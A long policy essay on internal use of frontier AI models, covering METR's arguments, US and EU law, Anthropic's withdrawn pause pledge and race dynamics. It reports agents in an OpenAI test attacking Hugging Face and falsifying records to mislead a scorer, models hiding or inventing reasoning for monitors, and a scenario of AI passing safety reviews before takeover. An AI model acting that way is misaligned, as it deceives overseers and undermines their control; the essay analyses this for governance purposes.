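Thieves can steal a model's weights from the first weeks of training. Selling access to a hosted model doesn't give anyone the weights, but release gives thieves a better reason to try by making the model's abilities known, and METR accepts that secrecy offers some protection. The company may also copy the weights to more data centres to serve its customers. Still, most of the danger exists before release and remains if the company decides against it. METR notes that this makes training much less reversible than use. A company can stop its staff from using a model in an afternoon, but somebody can still steal the weights until the company deletes them.

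Releasing a model adds far more to the danger of misuse than using it internally, because many more people can then use it. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 would use our company's model for a serious cyberattack. The expected number of attackers is 0.05 among 5,000 employees and 100 among 10 million customers. If filters stop 99 per cent of the attackers among customers, 1 is left. Release then produces about 20 times as many successful attackers as internal use, even though employees face no filters.

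This calculation leaves out how much harm each attacker could do. An employee may have an unrestricted version of the model and access to the company's own systems. METR is also concerned that a few people could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. Releasing the system may reduce that danger, because other people would then have something similar.

When the danger is the model's own conduct, release means more copies of the model in more unfamiliar settings. Inside the company, though, the model may be able to reach the code and training data of its successors. The attack on Hugging Face shows that release can matter little for this kind of danger, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. METR gave no example of this kind in January 2025, so the attack strengthens its argument. However, the attack took place in a test, and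 the public evidence about ordinary internal work, such as the few dozen incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, is milder.

METR's argument therefore works well for theft of a model and for a model's own conduct, but less well for ordinary crime, where release matters most. METR partly agrees, since it says testing before release is probably necessary for developing powerful AI responsibly, though not sufficient.

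METR wants companies to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer's outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. METR also wants better security, monitoring of internal use, published rules for these decisions and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

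METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses companies' internal use of AI instead of a single model. This approach is probably better for judging what a model does inside a company. The same model can be harmless in one internal tool and dangerous in another. Several models may also share passwords, code and monitoring, so a test of one model would miss a weakness in the monitoring that affects them all.

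### Can withholding a model make things worse?

If the danger starts inside the company, holding back a release may leave most of it in place. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, argues that holding back can even increase the danger. Its main concern is a takeover by a misaligned AI or by a small group of people using an AI.

The argument supposes that a company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one, which it then releases. If the new AI can take over and its goals lead it to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to develop the next one, and the cycle repeats. The takeover happens after a release, but the AI that did the earlier research has already shaped the goals of the one that takes over. A review before release comes too late, because the new AI may be good enough at appearing safe to pass it.

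Delaying each release widens the gap between the models the company has and the models everyone else knows about, but it doesn't slow this cycle. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 1 point a month on some scale. If it releases each one after three months, the public is 3 points behind. If it waits six months, the public is 6 points behind. If AI-assisted research then doubles the pace, the same six-month delay leaves the public 12 points behind.

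The post argues that a large gap gives society less time to understand the technology and respond to it, concentrates power, and denies outside researchers better tools and better systems to study. It tentatively suggests that a limited release to chosen partners, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a wider release. The post recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. For models that can automate all or nearly all AI research, it would reverse the usual order and have companies release them before using them for that research.

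The post raises several good objections to its own advice. Releasing a model lets rivals use it for their own research or imitate its outputs, which speeds up everyone. The author thinks this may be the biggest drawback. Delaying release also seems to reduce misuse in the near term, though the effect over several years is less clear. Delay may also be a first step towards slowing development, in which case the post's advice would discourage something useful.

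The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, arguing that the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Like Anthropic's own policy, that standard leaves out serious cyberattacks that fall short of one. The main danger from our company's model is misuse in the first weeks after release, and the post acknowledges that delay helps in that case. Its argument applies better to models that do much of a company's research.

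Outsiders can also learn about a model without being able to use it. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public, and METR's proposals rely on this kind of disclosure. A description may leave out abilities that the company's testers missed but customers would have found, and a hospital can't use it to repair its software. But disclosure gives governments and researchers some of the warning they would lose when a release is delayed, without giving attackers the model.

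### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By late 2026, some people close to the companies thought the gap might become permanent. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. According to her sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests found these models hard or even impossible to control. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version of it for the people monitoring them.

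The sources described a debate about whether companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some people thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against keeping the models internal, since the strongest systems would continue helping to build their successors where few outsiders could see them.

Nearly all of this depends on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Not all of them worked at the companies, and readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves. Two dozen people are enough to establish that a disagreement exists, but not to show how common a view is among thousands of employees.

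Public evidence supports one part of the account, the claim that the internal models are stronger than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. These results don't show whether anyone can control the models.

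In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve its security. Anthropic thus accepted METR's main point. Delaying pretraining also avoids the objection to withholding a release, because it slows the internal model as well as the public one.

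If the companies did keep their best models to themselves, outsiders would depend heavily on what the law makes them report.

### What triggers a legal duty

Three sets of rules cover at least part of this internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The third is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, describes measures they can adopt to show that they comply with the act.

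| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Training | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | The same, and they must file a disclosure statement | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold |
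| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Signatories assess risk continuously and proceed only if they judge it acceptable |
| Release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Confidential report to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to five days for the gravest kinds |

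These laws mostly require a company to write down how it will decide whether its staff can use a model, and to report certain things afterwards. None of them requires the company to get a government's permission before its staff use the model.

### California and New York

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. Most of the duties that matter for internal use apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles models that get around its oversight.

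It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement also covers released models that staff still use, so it fits the broader definition of internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues prefer. The law defines catastrophic risk broadly, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

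SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to METR for testing without first publishing a transparency report. The exemption seems sensible, since requiring a report first would discourage early testing by outsiders.

The rules on incidents leave a larger gap. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York uses the same wording. If a foreign intelligence service copied our company's unreleased model and used it quietly, this part of the definition wouldn't require a report, even though the best time to respond to a theft is before anyone gets hurt. METR put theft first among its three dangers.

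A developer must report an incident in which its model deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It isn't clear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and some agents falsified records of their actions. But the agents were mostly trying to mislead the test's scorer, and people could disagree about how much the attack revealed about catastrophic risk. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an incentive to decide that an incident doesn't count.

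The deadlines also don't start until the company learns about the incident. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents on 20 July. Counting from then, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline, and a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped Hugging Face during the week before OpenAI knew. New York's rule is a little stricter because its 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

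SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. These particular provisions don't protect a programmer with no safety duties. They also don't cover talking to a journalist, which may be one reason the sources in Mills's report wanted to remain unnamed. The RAISE Act has no such section.

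New York's law is slightly tougher than California's in other respects. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million each time. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and includes nothing about how dangerous the model is.

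The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If our company trained its model in California and only Californian staff used it, the Act probably wouldn't apply until release. If a team in a New York office also had access, the Act might apply before then. Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

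### The European Union

The European rules apply earlier in a model's life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that life as beginning with the large pretraining run. Before the run starts, a company should estimate how much computing the model will need in total. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before the model has any capabilities.

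A company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the high-risk class, for example because it is less capable than expected from the computing used to train it, but not because it has safeguards. The European Commission considers safeguards a way to manage the risk, and holds that the company must still assess that risk.

A company that signs the code takes on more obligations during development than either American law imposes. It agrees to proceed with developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation. It runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, which may depend on time, computing power or the number of people with access. It also protects the weights until it deletes or publishes them. The company still judges the risks itself, but it has promised to do so before the public gets access. OpenAI's November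 policy is similar, with reviews between stages.

The duties fall on a "provider", which the AI Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that never releases its model could argue that it isn't a provider.

The European Commission has partly answered whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company. According to its *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An earlier Commission document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), discusses companies that build a model into their own AI systems. It limits the exemption for purely internal processes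 to models without systemic risk. On that reading, the exemption wouldn't cover the most capable models.

Suppose our company's staff use its unreleased model to write the code for a product it sells in France. The model is arguably essential to that product, so the rules would apply. If they use it only to design experiments for the next model, the case for applying the rules is weaker. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

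The European Commission treats everything a company builds from one pretraining run as one model. If our company has released version 1 in Europe and then trains it further into a much stronger version 2 for staff only, version 2 is still part of a model on the market, and the company must still manage its risks. If the company starts again with a new pretraining run, it has a new model, and it is again unclear whether the law covers internal use, even though the new model may be just as dangerous.

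BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives a reporting deadline of two days when a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Theft of the weights seems to fit the description of a serious cybersecurity breach much better than it fits the American definitions.

### Six weeks before an announcement

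Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites this period as an example of the risk that rules for external deployment may miss. Suppose our company uses a model above both computing thresholds internally on the same dates before announcing it.

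California requires the company to have a public framework that covers internal use before the six weeks begin. The company might not have to send a risk summary during that period. If it reports every 13 weeks, there is about a 46 per cent chance that a reporting date falls within the six weeks. The duty also applies to "any assessment", so a company that hasn't yet assessed the new model may have little to send. On 7 April, the company gives the model to partners who will use it to repair their own software. This counts as deployment because the partners are third parties and their main purpose isn't evaluation, so the transparency report is due that day.

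New York's law would not yet have been in force. In 2027, the same events would have nearly the same result as in California if the company had developed or operated the model partly in New York. The main difference would be New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

In Europe, the company would have notified the Commission around the start of pretraining, probably months before any employee used the model. The Commission would know that a very large model was coming and how much computing it needed, but not how good it was at hacking. The full report on the model is due when the company places it on the EU market. If all the first partners were outside the Union, the report might not be due even on 7 April. It must describe how the company has already used the model, including any use in developing or checking other models, so the AI Office would learn about the six weeks after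 they had ended. The Commission couldn't impose fines for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026.

| Time | What California receives | What the Commission receives | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | Nothing about this model | An estimate of its computing | Nothing |
| The six weeks | Perhaps one confidential summary | Usually nothing, unless there is a serious incident | Nothing |
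| The announcement | The public transparency report | A full report, if the release includes the EU | The transparency report |

A company that never announced its model would stay in the middle row. California would keep receiving summaries and incident reports, but the company would never have to produce the transparency report. In Europe, it might never have to produce the full report either, depending on whether its internal use counted as placing the model on the market.

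AI Futures Notes criticises all three laws for giving companies a reason to delay releasing a model while they keep using it internally, since release brings duties that internal use doesn't. The criticism is partly right, because the public report is tied to release, but it probably overstates the delay. In California, the company can publish its report on the day of release, and most of the report summarises assessments that its framework requires anyway. The European rules could cause a longer wait, because signatories must complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market. The post's summary of the laws also omits the duties on internal use, which at least reduce secrecy.

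Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A developer would write one whenever it gave its staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the internal use was safe. They suggest that signs of insider threats should mainly go to regulators in confidence. They describe the existing rules as already requiring reports on internal use, which somewhat overstates the requirements, since California's wording is "any assessment" and the European code is voluntary.

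Under their proposal, our company would have to write its report around 24 February instead of waiting for the next quarterly date. A review like the one Anthropic held before it opened Mythos Preview to staff would probably supply enough material. But a report written on the first day would miss problems that appear only in real work, as the worst incidents with Mythos Preview did. The company would have to update the report as incidents came in, and a regulator would need enough staff to read the updates within those six weeks.

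## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and what developers do under competition

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before its staff use a new model, so the company mostly decides for itself whether to hold back. For more than two years, Anthropic had a written promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, the same day it gave its staff access to Mythos Preview.

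### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's original wording was less direct, saying that the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training more powerful models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

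The pledge was an if-then commitment, and it applied even if Anthropic's rivals went ahead without similar safeguards.

Anthropic kept the pledge through several revisions but changed some of the rules around it. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks that ASL-3 addressed. Anthropic may be right, but the change shows that a promise to pause until safeguards are adequate depends heavily on who decides what is adequate.

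Anthropic never had to pause under the pledge. It found the ASL-3 requirements manageable and left the higher levels largely undefined. The pledge would have been most burdensome at those levels, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching them.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers adopt security roughly equal to SL4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. For its own such models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

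Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals but no "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

The only remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

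| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed to do so |
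| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor can't make a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix. It is what the other rows leave out, and it seems to describe most of 2026.

After readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that the company had broken it.

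Version 3.4 also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools doubled the pace, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. The narrower definition fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also means the commitments in the appendix take effect later.

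### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies determine how fast the technology develops, and the developer that stopped loses much of its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had continued.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also describes three practical difficulties. First, its tests were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards needed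 at higher levels may be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Openly withdrawing the pledge does seem better than keeping one that requires nothing.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth much. A commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls Anthropic's employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting a similar one. The commenter argues that if this was the condition, Anthropic could have written it down.

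Anthropic didn't break the pause rule while it was in force, and it had always described the policy as open to revision. But people who took the pledge seriously reasonably expected it to last until it was needed, and competition was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it knew then that it probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it reached them.

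Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Whether a binding rule is better than flexibility depends on whether competition will distort the company's judgement when the time comes. An executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

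### When is it rational to race?

A developer that could build a system safely by going slowly may still go fast because it expects a rival to. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines this in a 2026 essay on capability restraint. In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligent AI. If your country builds it and the other doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country builds it first, the risk is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent.

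The best choice also depends on how much each country values the outcomes in which humanity survives, and Carlsmith gives no numbers for these. For one country, A, we can set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a world led by A at 1. A world led by the other country, B, is then worth *b* to A, which is less than 1, and the shared world that follows if neither rushes is worth *m*, which lies between *b* and 1.

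Suppose B rushes. If A holds back, B wins, and A can expect 0.4*b*. If A rushes too and wins with probability *w*, it can expect

*w* × 0.5 + (1 − *w*) × 0.4*b*.

If its rival rushes, A does better by rushing too. The advantage is *w*(0.5 − 0.4*b*), which is positive whenever A has any chance of winning.

Now suppose B holds back. A can expect 0.5 if it rushes and 0.9*m* if it also holds back, so it should hold back if *m* is above 0.56. If the shared world is worth the average of A's victory and B's victory, this is true whenever *b* is above 0.11. A would therefore rush only if it regarded B's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

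With *b* at 0.5, *m* at 0.75 and an even chance of winning, A's expected values are:

| | B rushes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A holds back | 0.20 | 0.675 |

If B's values are similar, the two stable outcomes are that both countries rush or both hold back, because neither gains by changing course alone. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, so each does best to join if the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does.

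A's best choice therefore depends on how likely B is to rush. With these numbers, A should hold back as long as it thinks that chance is below 54 per cent. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here. A company that drops a pledge because its competitors are racing also gives them a reason to expect it to race.

Several assumptions carry this result:

- Slowing down has to reduce the risk a great deal. In the example, holding back stops being the best reply once the risk when neither rushes is above 33 per cent. At 40 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer mutual restraint, worth 0.45 to each, to a mutual race, worth 0.35, but each could get 0.50 by rushing alone.
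- A's rushing must not add much risk when B is already rushing. If a two-sided race makes extinction more than 20 points likelier whoever wins, A should hold back even against a rival that rushes. Carlsmith notes that mutual restraint can then be the only rational outcome.
- Each side must think itself at least nearly as safe as the other. If B accepts that its own AI would be the more dangerous one, it should still race A unless it thinks a world led by A would be at least 80 per cent as good as one led by itself.
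- Both sides have to believe in the danger. A country that thinks the risk of extinction is tiny will probably rush whatever the other does, and may not want an agreement at all.

The example also has only two players. Suppose our company has four rivals, each 80 per cent likely to hold back, and a race starts if any one of them rushes. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one rushes is 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single rival. Because 59 per cent is above the 54 per cent limit, the company might have reason to race even if it trusts each rival.

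This gives some support to Anthropic's collective action argument, since Anthropic has several serious competitors. It is also an argument for regulation, because one law can bind every company in a country. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about such laws, though more hopeful about them than about agreements between countries.

Carlsmith also distinguishes "burning a lead", or using a lead to slow down without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. Under its original pledge, Anthropic might have had to drop out. Now it commits to slowing down alone only while it has a lead. Its commitment to match competitors that have strong safety measures resembles the best reply in a stag hunt, but it takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have such measures. In the two-country example, slightly less than even odds that the rival would hold back were enough to make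 holding back the better choice.

### What the companies' policies commit them to

Anthropic's policy was unusually specific. In December 2025, two months before the rewrite, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

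These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice in any framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
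| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established methods from other industries without any new science. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, the tolerance *t* in the earlier formula. Without that number, outsiders cannot check whether a company is within its own safety range.

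Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip gradually across the industry.

The scores measure what companies wrote down. The researchers acknowledge that companies may behave differently in practice, that scoring takes judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A high score is also weak evidence that a commitment will last, since the company with the highest score withdrew its best-known commitment within three months.

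### Do policies predict conduct?

Anthropic has a reasonable record of following its own procedures. Its 2024 review of its first year under the policy lists a few lapses that it judged to have posed minimal risk, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late and leaving basic elicitation techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). More recently, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological safeguards almost three months before the target date. Anthropic assessed itself in both cases, but it at least published its lapses as well as its success.

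Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by allowing more time between them. This was probably sensible, because rushed tests are worse. But a company that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it can keep a good record of compliance without becoming any safer.

Policies have been a much poorer guide to the big decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that its thresholds didn't clearly cover. Anthropic also loosened its rules, withdrawing its pledge to pause before the pledge could force a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies across the industry had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

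A written policy therefore seems to predict routine conduct, such as when a company will test or publish, better than whether the company will stop. Laws that make it an offence for a company to break its own framework might change this. California can fine a developer for doing so, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic responds to these laws partly through a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin describes this framework as weaker than Anthropic's main policy and without binding rules on internal use.

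### Restraint in late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. He returned to the subject on 30 November, the same day that OpenAI also called for developers to agree on common limits. Companies had carried out only part of what they announced or proposed that autumn.

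| Announcement | Already done | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators | Joint control of the pace, and coordination with China |
| The White House accord, September | Several leading companies signed | The companies will police themselves |
| OpenAI's call for common limits, 30 November | OpenAI published its proposal | Developers would not cross agreed thresholds without sufficient safeguards |
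| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | It didn't begin pretraining its next model in November, and moved staff to safety work | To begin in January, or later if it isn't satisfied |
| Anthropic's limit on AI research by new models, 30 November | Nothing reported yet | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to develop later ones |

Most of the items in the last column depend on other people. OpenAI can't create a common limit alone, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mainly proposes principles for a law. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) lists these principles as risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the pace of development. Under such a law, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. No current law described here allows them to do this in advance.

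The delay is the clearest case of restraint, because Anthropic could carry it out alone and began it before reaching an agreement with anyone. Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It also reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

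Reports differ on how much the company has stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well as the delay in training. Mathur describes only the training delay. The difference matters because staff could still use stronger models internally if the company paused only releases.

The 14-day wait addresses that internal use. It is much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in February, but it applies only to work on future models. If staff use a new model for other tasks during the wait, rare faults will have more time to show up before the model can affect its successors.

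Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required the delay. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told US regulators it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the models it expects to build, because it judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. The policy calls for stronger security and monitoring once the threshold is met, but it commits Anthropic to a delay only if it also has clear evidence of a lead or of strong safety measures at every competitor. Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead seems unlikely.

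It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. Amodei calls such delays costly. But the company's shares rose by about 8 per cent after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much harm, or thought that better security was worth it. A step that raises a company's value is weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety.

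Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worries that Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November will push it to protect its competitive advantage, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The pressure would be strongest if a rival took the lead, so one rise in the share price doesn't refute his worry.

Critics also question whether Anthropic can slow the race while trying to lead it. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top": Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Calvin points to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on faster AI research, while Amodei points to sacrifices such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's law. In *On Dario’s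 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that companies can copy good practices from one another but thinks that even Anthropic's are far from adequate. If he is right, the industry would not be safe even if every company matched Anthropic's practices.

Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the 2023 pledge, but it has no test, threshold or procedure for deciding when to stop. Anthropic may soon supply some of these. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by that date. At about the same time, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards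 are good enough to begin pretraining or whether to extend the delay. An extension would probably hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks, because it would have less of its lead left.
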